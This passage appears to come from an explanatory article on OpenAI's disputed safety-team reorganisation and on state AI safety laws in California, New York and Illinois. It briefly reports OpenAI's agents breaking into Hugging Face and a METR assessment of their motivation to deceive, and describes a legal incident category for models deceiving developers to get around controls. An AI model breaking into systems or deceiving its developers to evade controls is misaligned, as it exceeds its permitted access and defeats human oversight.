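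On August 18, TNW added a correction at the top of its article. OpenAI had told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It left the original article unchanged below the correction and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

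In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's answer also names one executive who oversees all the work, which the original article did not. Neither account gives the number of staff or their budget, or explains whether Jain can block a launch that the research executives want. Someone who read only the headline would have concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the work, while someone who read only the denial might have thought that nothing had changed.

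There is some evidence that the work continued. In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a level the company classes as critical. Someone at OpenAI could therefore still slow a model down, although the company has not said who made the decision. The decision also came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when many people were watching. August 2027 would be a better time for critics to check whether OpenAI still uses the same danger levels, who decides that a model has reached one, and whether the company has delayed anything since.

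### What state laws hold in place

California's SB 53 makes part of the second check a legal duty. Companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A company that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may not mislead the public about whether it is following the framework. Under a similar rule for its AI principles, Google could still have deleted the weapons pledge, but it would have had to publish and explain the change.

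New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires frameworks from developers above the same revenue level, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California. TNW put OpenAI's revenue in August at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. The publicity from a violation would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

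Both laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California defines these incidents narrowly. They include certain events that injure or kill people, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, and METR found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A company could therefore argue that a break-in like this was not reportable. The reports are not public, but the state office that receives them must publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027.

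Illinois goes further. Its law, SB 315, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors inside a company could check things that outsiders cannot, such as whether staff really ran the tests that the framework describes. Because the audits are annual, auditors will check again each year whether or not the company is in the news.

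These laws leave the most important choices to the companies. A company writes its own framework, decides how much risk is too much and chooses what to do about it. It can lower its standards if it publishes the change, and an auditor may then confirm that it followed the weaker standards. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company makes sure staff carry it out, but does not require the company to keep any particular team or budget, so OpenAI could reorganise its safety staff again. A company also does not need the state's permission to release a model.

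The framework duties in California's SB 53 apply only to catastrophic risks, so they do not cover most of the harms critics have pressed companies about, such as biased face analysis, chatbots that flirt with children and a decision not to report a violent user to the police. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Google therefore does not have to cover the Pentagon's lawful uses of Gemini in its framework, and its contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose."
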